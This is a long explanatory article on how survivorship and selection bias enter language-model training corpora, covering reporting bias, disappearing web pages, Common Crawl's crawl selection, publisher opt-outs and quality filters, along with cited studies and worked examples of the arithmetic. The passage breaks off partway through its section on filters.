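# Survivorship bias in the text that language models learn from

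## How text is selected before a model learns from it

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it processes a corpus of trillions of words, mostly from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts each next word well. Most of what it can state about companies, medicines or wars comes from that corpus. A text is in the corpus only if someone wrote it, published it and kept it available, and the people who built the corpus collected it and kept it. The corpus is therefore not a random sample of what happens in the world. It is missing events that nobody wrote about and events whose texts were lost or excluded at a later step.

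Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that passed a selection, when passing is related to what is being judged. The usual example comes from the Second World War, when the American military leaned towards armouring its bombers where returning planes had the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald reasoned that planes hit in the most vulnerable parts had tended not to return, so a part with few holes was probably weak. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found that the surviving memoranda contain no recommendations, although in the popular version Wald also tells the generals where to put the armour. Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis did confirm the reasoning in a later note.

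Language models add a step, training, between the selection of text and any resulting error. A corpus can over-represent some kind of event without misleading the model trained on it, and some of a model's errors have causes other than selection. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the corpus is skewed, that the model is skewed, and that the corpus caused the model's error, which is usually the hardest to show.

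### From an event to a training example

Before a model can learn that a small software company closed after fourteen months, somebody has to write about it. Journalists interview the founders of companies that grow, while a company that closes may get only one line in an official register. This gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them is called reporting bias.

Suppose a founder writes an honest account of a company that failed. An editor may reject it, or the founder may decide not to publish it. This is publication bias, a term researchers mostly use to mean that studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Even if the account goes online, it may later disappear, because a dead company's domain lapses when nobody pays to renew it. Link rot, the gradual disappearance of web pages, is a literal form of survivorship bias, since only the pages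 that survive can still be collected.

Next, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, must reach the page. The best-known collection of crawled pages is Common Crawl, the non-profit archive from which most open training corpora come. It does not hold the whole web, and a page that few others link to is easy to miss, which creates coverage bias. A filter, which is a rule or classifier, then determines which crawled documents stay in the corpus. Filtering bias may remove the founder's account at this stage if the founder swears a lot or writes unlike the texts that the filter's designers took as their model of quality.

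In the last stage, developers set the training mix by giving each source a weight, so a model may train on an encyclopedia article several times and a blog post once or never. These weights can add to the earlier losses or offset some of them.

### Odds, survival rates and a worked example

The survival rate of a kind of text is the share that gets through a stage, or through the whole series. Divide the survival rate of one kind by that of another and the result is the survival ratio. Suppose that a share p of ventures succeed, that successes leave a text in the corpus at rate s, and that failures do so at rate f. Out of N ventures, the corpus then holds N × p × s texts about successes and N × (1 − p) × f texts about failures. Dividing the first by the second gives

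odds in the corpus = [p / (1 − p)] × [s / f] = odds in the world × survival ratio.

If 10% of ventures succeed, and half the successes but only a tenth of the failures leave a text, then 1,000 ventures leave 50 texts from the 100 successes and 90 from the 900 failures. Successes make up about 36% of these 140 texts. The odds of success rise from 1 to 9 among ventures to 5 to 9 among texts because successes are five times as likely to leave a text.

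A ratio of 5 can build up over several stages even if no single editor, crawler or filter is badly biased. The ratios multiply from stage to stage, provided each is calculated among the texts that reached that stage, so four stages with a ratio of 1.5 each give an overall ratio of about 5.06.

The number of ventures, N, cancels out of the formula, so more text of the same kind does not reduce the bias. With 140 texts, the share of successes has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With 1.4 million, the standard error falls to about 0.04 points, but the estimate is then very close to 36%, which is still wrong. No one can detect the bias from the texts alone, because the same corpus would result if 36% of ventures succeeded and every kind of text survived equally well, or if half succeeded and failures were better documented. Detecting it requires outside information about the ventures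 that left no text.

Wald knew how many planes had set out as well as the damage to those that returned. In the example that Casselman works through, 400 planes set out and 380 returned, 60 of them with holes. Wald assumed that enemy fire had downed the missing 20. If every hit is also equally dangerous, a plane survives each one with a probability of about 0.85. That figure can't be calculated from the holes alone, without the number of planes sent out. For ventures, the equivalent would be a register that records closures as reliably as openings.

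Selection can distort apparent causes as well as proportions. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) describes a study of start-up success that covers only companies still in business. Strong technical founders and plenty of venture capital are common among these companies and appear to explain their success, but many of the failed companies had them too. This is the limiting case, in which no failures survive selection. The corpus contains only successes whatever the true success rate, so they can't be compared with failures.

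### Reporting bias, the earliest selection

The first selection is in what people write down, and later stages can only work with that text. The standard treatment of this selection is Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), which uses phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. "Was late" occurred about fifteen times as often as "was on time". "Won the race" outnumbered "lost the race" by more than six to one, although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

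Their explanation is that speakers leave out what they can expect the listener to know already (the philosopher Paul Grice made this a maxim of conversation) and dwell on what interests people. For example, people don't mention that a man has two legs. Builders of knowledge bases ran into this effect early. Cyc, a hand-built database of common sense, at one point inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in the database from that time was.

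For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme list both real events and mentions, which allows a rough estimate of how much text each event leaves:

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

That puts the ratio between plane and car crashes at around 18,000, which is far from 1 even though the estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The crashes are from one country in one year, while the mentions are from text about any place and time, and many texts are about the same disaster.

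Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) used colour to test whether models inherit the skew. In Google's corpus of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". For *The World of an Octopus*, the researchers asked crowdworkers to rate how often 521 familiar objects come in each of eleven colours, then compared the ratings with the books and with the language models of the time. For objects with one typical colour, counting word pairs in the books picked the right colour 43.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for the best model. Across the models, predictions matched the text more closely than they matched the crowdworkers' ratings.

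A year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested larger models on the same objects and found a different result. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM reached 82.3% and 80.8% accuracy. As PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, its correlation with human ratings over all the objects rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while its correlation with the book counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60. The books are not the models' training data, and counts of word pairs miss sentences such as "most bananas are yellow". But the training data seems unlikely to differ enough from the books to explain a doubling of accuracy. More likely, the text was still skewed and the larger models stopped reproducing the skew.

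In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that more data does not always make up for what people leave out. Their evidence comes from vision-language models, which learn from images paired with captions. Captions tend to omit where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what comes before or after. The researchers searched the captions of LAION-2B, a web-scale collection, for keywords of each type and checked samples by hand. They estimate that spatial relations appear in 0.1% of captions, negation in 0.1%, time in 0.2% and counting in 1.7%. For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%.

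They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open family of models that match images to captions, across five model sizes and training sets of 80 million to 2 billion pairs. From the smallest listed model to the largest, accuracy on spatial questions fell from 30.6% to 28.4%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on negation rose from 11.5% to 12.7%, still well below guessing, because the models tend to ignore the word "not". Accuracy on time questions fell from 58.5% to 52.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Only counting improved clearly, from 43.4% to 59.0%, and it is also the least rare of the four in the captions. Adding translated captions from other languages did not help overall either, and it made counting much worse.

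The title claims more than this supports. Other models in the same study, from 2024, did very well on some of the tests. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 98.5% of the spatial questions correctly, and OpenAI's o1 answered 97.0% of those about time, though the best score on negation was o1's 64.7%. The makers of these models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this came from scale and how much from data collected for the purpose. Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, scored 98.3% on the spatial test, while the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B scored only 61.7%. This suggests that the data mattered, though the two models also differ in other ways.

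Kamath and colleagues establish well that the omissions are a habit of the writers. They gave people the same 100 photographs with different instructions. Under the instructions of COCO, an older caption collection, 2 of the 100 captions contained a real negation and 2 a real reference to before or after. When the researchers asked for these things, the figures rose to 52 and 44. They then ran a small fine-tuning experiment to test whether the missing text matters to a model. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 49.8% on counting, 50.7% after further training on 26,000 ordinary examples, and 54.4% after training on the same number with 39% of them about counting. This is closer to causal evidence than the scaling curves are, because the mix of data changes while the amount stays fixed. However, the gain over training on ordinary examples is under four points, and the added examples came from a counting dataset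 rather than from the new captions.

Scale may have helped with bananas and not with "left of" because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, colours carry over between objects. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same black, while "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. It probably also matters that yellow bananas are under-reported in books but not absent from them. A better learner can recover a missing fact if the corpus holds it in some other form, but 0.1% of captions may contain too little to recover.

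### Why a skewed corpus need not give a skewed belief

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word in context, so the model need not reproduce the 36% success rate that a tally of the ventures in its corpus would give. After "the share of new ventures that succeed is", the continuations in the corpus come from statistical bulletins and business-school papers, which may well give the true rate of 10%. After "Anna quit her job to found a company, and two years later", they come from stories that somebody thought worth telling. The same model could answer 10% to a direct question and still write fiction in which a third of founders succeed.

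The corpus also contains texts about the selection itself, including many retellings of the story about Wald. A model that has learned that failures leave a fifth as much text as successes has the information to divide the odds of 5 to 9 by 5 and recover the original 1 to 9. Ordinary sentences help too, because, as Gordon and Van Durme note, people reveal what is normal when they take it for granted or report an exception. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break.

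So a model can escape the skew, but models have a mediocre record on base rates, meaning how often something happens in the whole population of cases. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared models with ten large datasets on the US population. For example, they asked whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and took the model's distribution from its probabilities for "yes" and "no" or from many repeated answers. The models did poorly overall. This way of asking may be closer to Anna's story than to a request for a percentage. *OpenEstimate* (2025) tested models' explicit estimates of real-world quantities. These beat an estimate from five random observations in roughly 40 to 70% of cases, but the advantage faded quickly as the number of observations grew. Neither result shows whether the errors come from what the corpus left out.

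### Belief, calibration and value in a model

Claims about a model's "beliefs" need a testable definition. One philosophical tradition holds that a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it holds that belief and acts rationally. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) applied this idea to 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case, they gave a model 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet, then checked whether one inferred number between 0 and 1 could predict the answers they had held back.

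For the most capable models, a single number for the model's degree of confidence correctly ranked its responses to two cases about 80 to 95% of the time. One stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less coherent and often required better odds when a decision was framed as a bet. A belief is therefore the degree of confidence that best predicts what a model answers and does across differently worded prompts, and the easiest way to measure it in a strong model is to ask for a probability. It helps to ask more than once, because in two models that Smolin and Wilder examined, about half of the variation between answers to the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write first.

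Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, prefer to examine a model's internal activations. They discuss probes, small separate programs that use these activations to detect whether the model represents a sentence as true. In their view, such a representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used in producing the model's output to count as belief-like. The last condition matters because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. For questions about corpora, the behavioural measure is usually enough because it captures the estimate a user would get.

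A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the events it gives a 30% chance happen. To measure this, researchers group forecasts by stated probability and average the gaps between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) used a similar measure on models that estimated how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, and found average errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Those models were given other agents' results, and models do much worse from memory. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate 400 population statistics with 95% intervals, and the intervals contained the true value in only 9 to 44% of cases. On questions from an American health survey, the median guess was 18.0%, while the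 median true value was 40.3%. The guesses might be low because people seldom write about common conditions, or because the models tend to guess low when unsure. The study did not compare the guesses with any text.

The Brier score measures forecast quality as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. If 10% of ventures succeed, a model that gives each of them 10% scores 0.09 on average and one that gives each 36% scores about 0.158. The difference is the square of the gap between the two probabilities, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The 10% model is perfectly calibrated but can't tell good ventures from bad, and a model that could would score lower still. The 36% model would look perfectly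 calibrated if tested on the ventures in its own corpus, so a fair test needs ventures chosen without regard to whether anyone wrote about them.

A model's values are its stable preferences among outcomes, which show in its choices once its beliefs are accounted for. Two models may both put a patient's chance of kidney disease at 20%, yet only one orders the test, because it treats a missed case as worse than the other does. A model that orders the test whenever the chance is at least 20% is in effect counting a missed case as four times as bad as a needless test. Smolin and Wilder estimate this threshold separately from the belief, so it can measure a value when the prompt does not dictate the trade-off. More commonly, researchers give models questionnaires or forced choices in many wordings and see which preferences stay consistent.

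The frequency of words in text may also affect reward models, which developers train to score answers and then use to steer an assistant. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten of them with prompts about the best, greatest and worst things. For "best", all ten gave higher scores to words that are more frequent in English. Positive words are more frequent in general, however, and after the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect remained in only two of the ten models for "best", but in eight for "worst".

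## Web pages that disappear, are never crawled or are withdrawn

Even if a founder publishes an honest account of a failed company, the page may disappear, never be crawled or be closed to crawlers. Researchers have measured fairly well how many pages disappear and how many sites disallow crawlers. There is much less evidence on whether these losses change a trained model, and the most direct evidence comes from experiments on small models.

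### How many pages disappear

For the Pew Research Center study *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) drew a random sample of 999,989 page addresses from Common Crawl, about 91,000 for each year from 2013 to 2023, and tried to open them in October and November 2023. Of the pages that Common Crawl had found in 2013, 38% no longer existed, compared with 22% of the pages from 2021 and 8% of those from earlier in 2023. Across all eleven years, 25% of the pages no longer existed.

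This is a cautious count. The researchers treated a page as gone only if its domain had stopped working or the server returned one of nine error codes, such as "404 Not Found". They counted a page as alive even if its text had changed completely, or if it had been deleted but the site returned an ordinary-looking page instead of an error.

Most of the missing pages (16% of the whole sample) were individual pages gone from sites that still worked. The other 9% of the sample was missing because the entire domain had stopped working. Some of these domains may have belonged to companies that had closed, but the study did not cover who had owned them.

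A loss of 38% biases a corpus only if the lost pages differ from those that remain, and the study has more evidence on this for Twitter than for the web at large. Chapekis and colleagues followed nearly five million tweets from spring 2023 for up to three months, and 18% of them vanished from public view. The share was nearly half for tweets in Turkish and more than half for tweets from accounts that still had the default profile picture. Turkish tweets were therefore roughly 0.6 times as likely to stay public as tweets in general. In 60% of cases the whole account had gone private or disappeared, so the selection was mostly by account and only indirectly by what the tweets said.

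The web figures are an imperfect guide to what is missing from training data, for two reasons. First, the sample came from Common Crawl, so it excludes pages that disappeared before the crawler reached them. A page that stays up for ten years has dozens of chances to be crawled, while one that stays up for a fortnight may have none. Very short lives may be common, at least on social media, where half of the tweets that vanished did so within six days. The true loss is therefore probably higher than 38%. Second, the sample depends on how Common Crawl chose pages at the time. It changed its method in 2017, which may be why the losses don't fall steadily from year to year (26% for the 2017 pages, but 32% for those from 2019).

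Pew's 38% figure can't be used to estimate how much of the 2013 web is missing from a model's training data, because Common Crawl had already fetched every vanished page in Pew's sample and it keeps its old crawls. A page that has disappeared from the live web can still enter a corpus that somebody builds next year. Link rot removes a text from training data only if the page disappears before its first capture, or if the people who build the corpus use only recent crawls.

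### How Common Crawl chooses pages

A crawler can only save a page while it is online, so a lot depends on which pages it visits. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), Baack interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer in 2023. Common Crawl's database then held 25 billion known addresses, and each monthly crawl stopped at around three billion. The director said the limit was there for quality, because a crawl ten times as large would take in lower-ranked pages and more junk. Crawls have not grown since, and Common Crawl put its September 2026 crawl at 2.17 billion pages.

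Since 2017 the ranking has relied on harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a domain is to all the others in the network of links. For a domain x it is

H(x) = sum of 1 / d(y, x) over all other domains y,

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A domain with three others linking to it directly, and ten more at two steps, scores 3 × 1 + 10 × ½ = 8. Every linking domain counts the same, however important it is. According to Common Crawl, this keeps out spam better than other measures of the kind.

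Each page inherits its domain's score, so an excellent page on an obscure site starts with a low score. The engineer Sebastian Nagel explained the next steps on Common Crawl's mailing list, in reply to Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. For each address in the database, the software adds a little to the page's score for every day since the last fetch, and more if it has never fetched the page. It subtracts a little for every day since the crawler last saw a link to the page, and a set amount if the page was missing or unchanged last time. It then drops addresses below a threshold, sorts the rest by score and takes the top ones from each domain until it reaches that domain's limit.

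A domain's rank also determines how many of its addresses enter the database, and an address drops out if the crawler has not come across it for 13 months. The founder's account is on a personal site with two or three incoming links, so the site ranks low and few of its addresses get in. Once the sites that linked to the account remove their links, the page may drop out of the database even though it is still online.

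The allowance for new and neglected pages partly offsets this. Even so, Baack found that about half of the addresses in a monthly crawl had been in an earlier one, partly because domains such as Wikipedia score high every time. Most of the text is in English, partly because the crawler runs in the United States and multilingual sites tend to serve it their English version. Common Crawl rarely includes PDFs and takes only some of the pages on each site. It also cuts off large files, at 1 MiB until March 2025 and at 5 MiB since.

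A single crawl understates what the archive holds. Common Crawl (2026) explained on its blog that its crawler learns which pages seldom change and revisits them less and less often. This is sensible for an archive, but a corpus built from the latest few crawls can miss those pages. The last post on a defunct company's blog, for example, never changes, so it is the sort of page that the crawler will have fetched once, years ago.

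### Estimating what the crawler missed

Nobody can count the pages that no crawler fetched, but ecologists estimate populations they can't count, such as the fish in a lake, with a method called capture-recapture. If they catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back, and 20 of the next 100 they catch have marks, then the first catch was about a fifth of the population, and the lake holds about 500 fish. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) adapts this method to repeated crawls of the same part of the web, which is harder because pages disappear and new ones appear between crawls.

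They treat the web as an urn that holds N pages. Between one crawl and the next, a share α of the pages survives and new pages replace the rest, so N stays the same. Each crawl then draws a share c of the urn at random, and c is the coverage they want to know. Take any page from the first crawl. It is still alive Δt rounds later with probability α^Δt, and if it is alive, the later crawl catches it with probability c. The share of the first crawl that turns up again is therefore

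g(Δt) = c · α^Δt.

Taking logarithms gives log g = log c + Δt · log α, which is a straight line in Δt. The overlap g is easy to count for any two crawls. If we plot log g against the time between crawls, the slope gives the survival rate α and the intercept gives the coverage c. The intercept represents two independent crawls made at the same moment, as in the fish example.

Paris, Paris and Baumann tried this on the German Academic Web, a series of 15 crawls between 2013 and 2021 that each started from about 150 university sites and stopped after about 100 million records. The line fitted well (R² = 0.95) and gave a coverage of about 46% and a survival rate of 73% a year, so half of the pages are gone after about 2.2 years. An older study that followed individual pages had found a similar rate of loss.

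The model also shows how much a short life reduces a page's chance of ever being crawled. Let p be the chance that at least one crawl catches the page. The next crawl catches it with probability c. With probability α(1 − c), the crawl misses it but the page survives, and its chance of being caught later is again p. So p = c + α(1 − c)p, which gives p = c / (1 − α(1 − c)). The German crawls came twice a year, and a survival rate of 73% a year is about 85% per half-year, so an average page also had an 85% chance of being caught at some point. If only half of a second kind of page survived from one crawl to the next, each would have a 63% chance. The survival ratio is about 1.35 in favour of the longer-lived pages, although the crawler treats both kinds alike.

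The difference is larger when a corpus builder pools many crawls and keeps every copy of each page. On the same assumptions, the average page appears in 3.2 crawls and the short-lived one in 0.9, a ratio of 3.4. Keeping only one copy of each page gives the earlier, smaller ratio.

All of this assumes that a crawl is a random draw, but real crawlers keep going back to well-linked pages. That raises the overlap and makes coverage look better than it is. The 46% is also a share of only the pages this crawler could have reached from its starting points, so it doesn't count pages that have no links leading to them.

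### A stable core and a changing remainder

A second paper, *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), addresses the unevenness. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, who all work for the Common Crawl Foundation, studied 51 of its crawls from 2020 to 2025, counting domains instead of pages. They measured the overlap between pairs of crawls and the running total of different domains found over consecutive crawls.

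In a uniform urn, both should give the same c and α. The running total grows by the share of each crawl that is new, and this share approaches a constant in the long run. Let ν be the unseen share of the urn. After each round, ν is the sum of the new arrivals, 1 − α, and the pages that were unseen before, missed again and still alive, α(1 − c)ν. Once ν stops changing, this gives ν = (1 − α) / (1 − α(1 − c)). Faster turnover makes the total grow faster, so its growth provides a second way to estimate c and α.

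For Common Crawl, the overlaps suggest that domains last a long time, but the running total suggests a much faster turnover. This is probably because recurring domains dominate the overlaps, while new ones dominate the growth of the total. Paris and colleagues therefore split the urn into two parts. A share κ of the domains forms a core that never disappears and is in every crawl, and the remainder has its own coverage and survival rate. Both measurements then put the core at about 0.4 of the domains. They still give somewhat different values for the coverage of the remainder, which suggests that it is also a mixture.

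Every crawl includes the whole core but only part of the remainder, so the core makes up a larger share of a crawl than of the urn. Its share of the crawl is κ / (κ + (1 − κ)c), where c is now the coverage of the remainder. The table gives this share for 1,000 domains, with 400 in the core as the paper estimates. The coverage values are assumptions, although the highest matches the figure of about 0.78 that Paris and colleagues give for Common Crawl's domains.

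| Assumed coverage of the remainder | Core domains in the crawl | Other domains in the crawl | Core's share of the crawl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.78 | 400 | 468 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 300 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 400 | 120 | 77% |

Core domains survive at twice the rate of other domains when coverage is 0.5, and at about 1.3 times the rate when it is 0.78. The gap is probably wider when measured in pages, because well-ranked domains are also allowed more pages.

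The figure of 0.4 may be too high. Under the split model, two crawls many years apart share only the core, so their overlap levels off at a floor, which Paris and colleagues take as κ, the core's share of the domains. But they define overlap as a share of a crawl, and by their own formula the core's share of a crawl is larger than κ. If the core makes up 40% of a crawl, and the crawl covers half of the domains outside the core, then the core is only 25% of the domains. The estimate from the running total doesn't have this problem and also comes out near 0.4, though they consider it the looser of the two.

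Either way, a large group of well-linked domains appears in every crawl, while the rest appear in only some. Organisations that have lasted are probably over-represented in that group, since links take years to accumulate, but neither paper covers who runs the domains.

### Sites that shut crawlers out

The losses so far are mostly accidental, but since 2023 site owners have also been withdrawing text on purpose. They usually do this through robots.txt, a public file that lists the crawlers a site does not want and the parts of the site they should avoid. Crawlers follow it voluntarily. Common Crawl does, and its crawler, CCBot, is among those that sites most often exclude.

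*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, classified using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The study checked the sites' robots.txt files for rules against 63 AI-related crawlers. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one of these crawlers completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites listed an average of 15.5 of the crawlers, while misinformation sites listed fewer than one.

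Between September 2023 and May 2025, the share of reputable sites that excluded CCBot rose from 4.8% to 48.3%, while the share of misinformation sites that did so rose from 1.0% to 3.1%. For a crawler that obeys these exclusions, the ratio of the share of misinformation sites it can still collect to the share of reputable ones therefore rose from 1.04 to about 1.87. This ratio counts sites, and a large newspaper publishes far more than a typical conspiracy site, so the ratio for text could be quite different. It also applies only to new crawls. Older crawls remain available, so the imbalance should mostly affect what a model learns about recent events.

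Popularity might explain part of the contrast, since big sites have staff to manage crawler access. The two groups behaved similarly among roughly the 10,000 most visited websites and differed among less visited ones. But ten of the 14 working misinformation sites among the most visited did not completely ban any AI crawler.

The robots.txt figures are a weaker measure of what crawlers can fetch, because a site can also refuse requests from crawlers it recognises. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by sending requests under the names of two crawlers associated with Anthropic. For the one called ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused. Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both crawlers, only one had a matching rule in its robots.txt file. Some misinformation sites that look open in the robots.txt figures therefore block crawlers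 by other means.

Crawlers can also break the rules. *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes how AI bots disregarded the stated refusal of a local newsroom in the San Francisco Bay Area until it found a way to block them. Earlier research cited by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt, with some exceptions, and that some bots use false names. News sites seem to follow such cases closely. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 of the reputable sites switched from allowing it partial access to allowing it none.

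Money is a large part of why site owners block crawlers. On the technology blog Techdirt, Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in June 2026 that they fear losing advertising and licensing revenue. She opposes most of the blocking but finds many of the worries understandable, and adds that AI bots can slow a site down or take it offline. A publisher can block crawlers and sell the same articles to an AI company. Its text then goes missing from the open corpora that researchers can inspect, but not necessarily from the training data of a developer that can pay. So although a robots.txt rule is good evidence of what a publisher wants, it is weak evidence of what any particular model has learned from.

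### The Wayback Machine

The dispute has spread to the Internet Archive, the non-profit library whose Wayback Machine has kept copies of web pages since 1996. In January 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab reported that The New York Times, The Guardian and USA Today Co. had begun blocking it. By May, Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, had counted over 340 American local outlets doing so, many in chains such as McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing. Some European media also block it, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*.

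The publishers worry that AI companies will take from the archive what they can't take from the sites. Nicholas Thompson, the head of The Atlantic, has argued that whatever goes into the Wayback Machine will end up with the big AI companies and many smaller ones. None of the publishers that Deck and Tameez spoke to could confirm that this had happened to them, but that is weak reassurance because AI companies seldom disclose where their text comes from. The Internet Archive, which is a party to the dispute, calls the fear unfounded and points to its limits on automated downloads. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026) compares the blocking to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies.

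Blocking the Wayback Machine may have little direct effect on training data, because it does not remove pages from Common Crawl, which makes its own collection. The loss is greater for people who want to check what the web used to contain. The Internet Archive found that its Wayback Machine holds about 15% of the pages that Pew counted as vanished. Common Crawl captured all of those vanished pages, but it distributes its data in bulk files, which makes it hard to read a single page.

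Researchers who study opt-outs also depend on the Wayback Machine. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues could measure the growth in blocking from 2023 to 2025 only because they could look up old robots.txt files there. Another team had to leave The Guardian out of a similar timeline because the newspaper's robots.txt files were not accessible through the archive.

### What opt-outs do to a trained model

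The main contribution of *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) is a paired pretraining experiment, which can test whether a skewed corpus produces a skewed model. In paired pretraining, researchers train two models that differ only in how their corpora were selected, so any consistent difference between the models must come from the selection. Fan and colleagues started with FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational pages from Common Crawl. They made a second version that left out every site whose robots.txt file, as of January 2025, blocked any of about a dozen AI and web crawlers, which removed 8% of the text. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from each version.

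On ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the pages averaged 42.5% and the one trained without the opted-out pages averaged 42.8%. The second model's lead comes from a single test, Winogrande, where it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. Without that test, it would be behind by 0.3 points. Both differences are too small to mean much. Fan and colleagues then removed the pages of 1,158 news publishers, as if the whole industry had opted out, and the average was 42.6%.

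Performance did not drop even on questions about political claims and about facts that change over time, where news should help most. This is probably because text from news articles also appears on other sites. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that share a run of 50 consecutive tokens with an article on the New York Times site. These made up 0.354% of the full corpus and still 0.267% of the reduced one. Blogs and other sites had quoted the articles or copied them outright, and those copies remain when a publisher withdraws its own pages.

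The copying of articles onto other sites limits how far the contrast between reputable and misinformation sites can carry over into models, but it probably protects some texts much better than others. A New York Times story gets copied widely, while the only report of a council meeting may be on one page of a local paper's site. Tests of general knowledge would not detect the loss of that page.

More specific tests do show some losses. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions from New York Times articles. The model trained on everything got 28.9% right, and the one trained without the opted-out pages got 27.5%. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a loss of specific knowledge, but the sampling error of each score is about 1.4 points, as large as the difference. Both models also scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

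The evidence on medicine is stronger. In a second set of runs, the researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from medical sites that had opted out, such as WebMD and BioMed Central. The medical pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding the opted-out news pages had no comparable effect, perhaps because the news sites on their list supplied only about one billion tokens, compared with about ten billion from the medical sites. After a much shorter initial training, however, the medical pages had brought no clear gain, so the result depends on a few runs.

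The model trained without the opted-out pages was noticeably worse at a group of questions containing statements that people had altered to mislead a model. Of the results, this is the closest to a change in beliefs. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist falsified facts, which would fit a web where reputable sites opt out of crawling and misinformation sites do not. But they offer this only as a likely explanation, and they did not test it more directly by training a model on a corpus with the misinformation sites removed instead.

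The withdrawal of pages could affect larger models more or less than smaller ones. Larger models remember more of their training text, including rare facts that appear on a single page, so they can lose more when that page is withdrawn. But they are also better at recovering a fact from scattered copies. Fan and colleagues leave the question open, and their corpus reflects the opt-outs of January 2025. They tested whether models could answer questions correctly. Testing whether withdrawal shifts a model's estimate of how often something happens would require outside records, such as the register of company closures.

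## Quality and toxicity filters, and whose writing they remove

Even if the crawler fetches the founder's account of the failed company, the account still has to get through the filters, and most of what a crawler fetches does not. A well-documented example is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google researchers built from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 1.1 billion English pages and 1.4 trillion tokens in that snapshot. The finished corpus had 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens, about a third of the pages and a ninth of the text.

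Most of the text that filters remove is no loss, because raw web text is full of menus, computer code, spam and privacy policies that thousands of sites share. But filters also remove ordinary writing, and more of it from some people than from others. Researchers have measured this disparity in corpora many times but have done little to test whether it changes the models.

### How each kind of filter decides

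The simplest kind of filter is a word blocklist. C4's builders discarded every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words, which was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list includes "sex", so the filter can remove health advice as well as pornography.

Language identification uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that a page is in English. C4 required a probability of at least 0.99, while many later corpora accept 0.5 or 0.65 from a different classifier. This filter favors pages in one language, so a page that gives the same notice in English and Chinese may fail.

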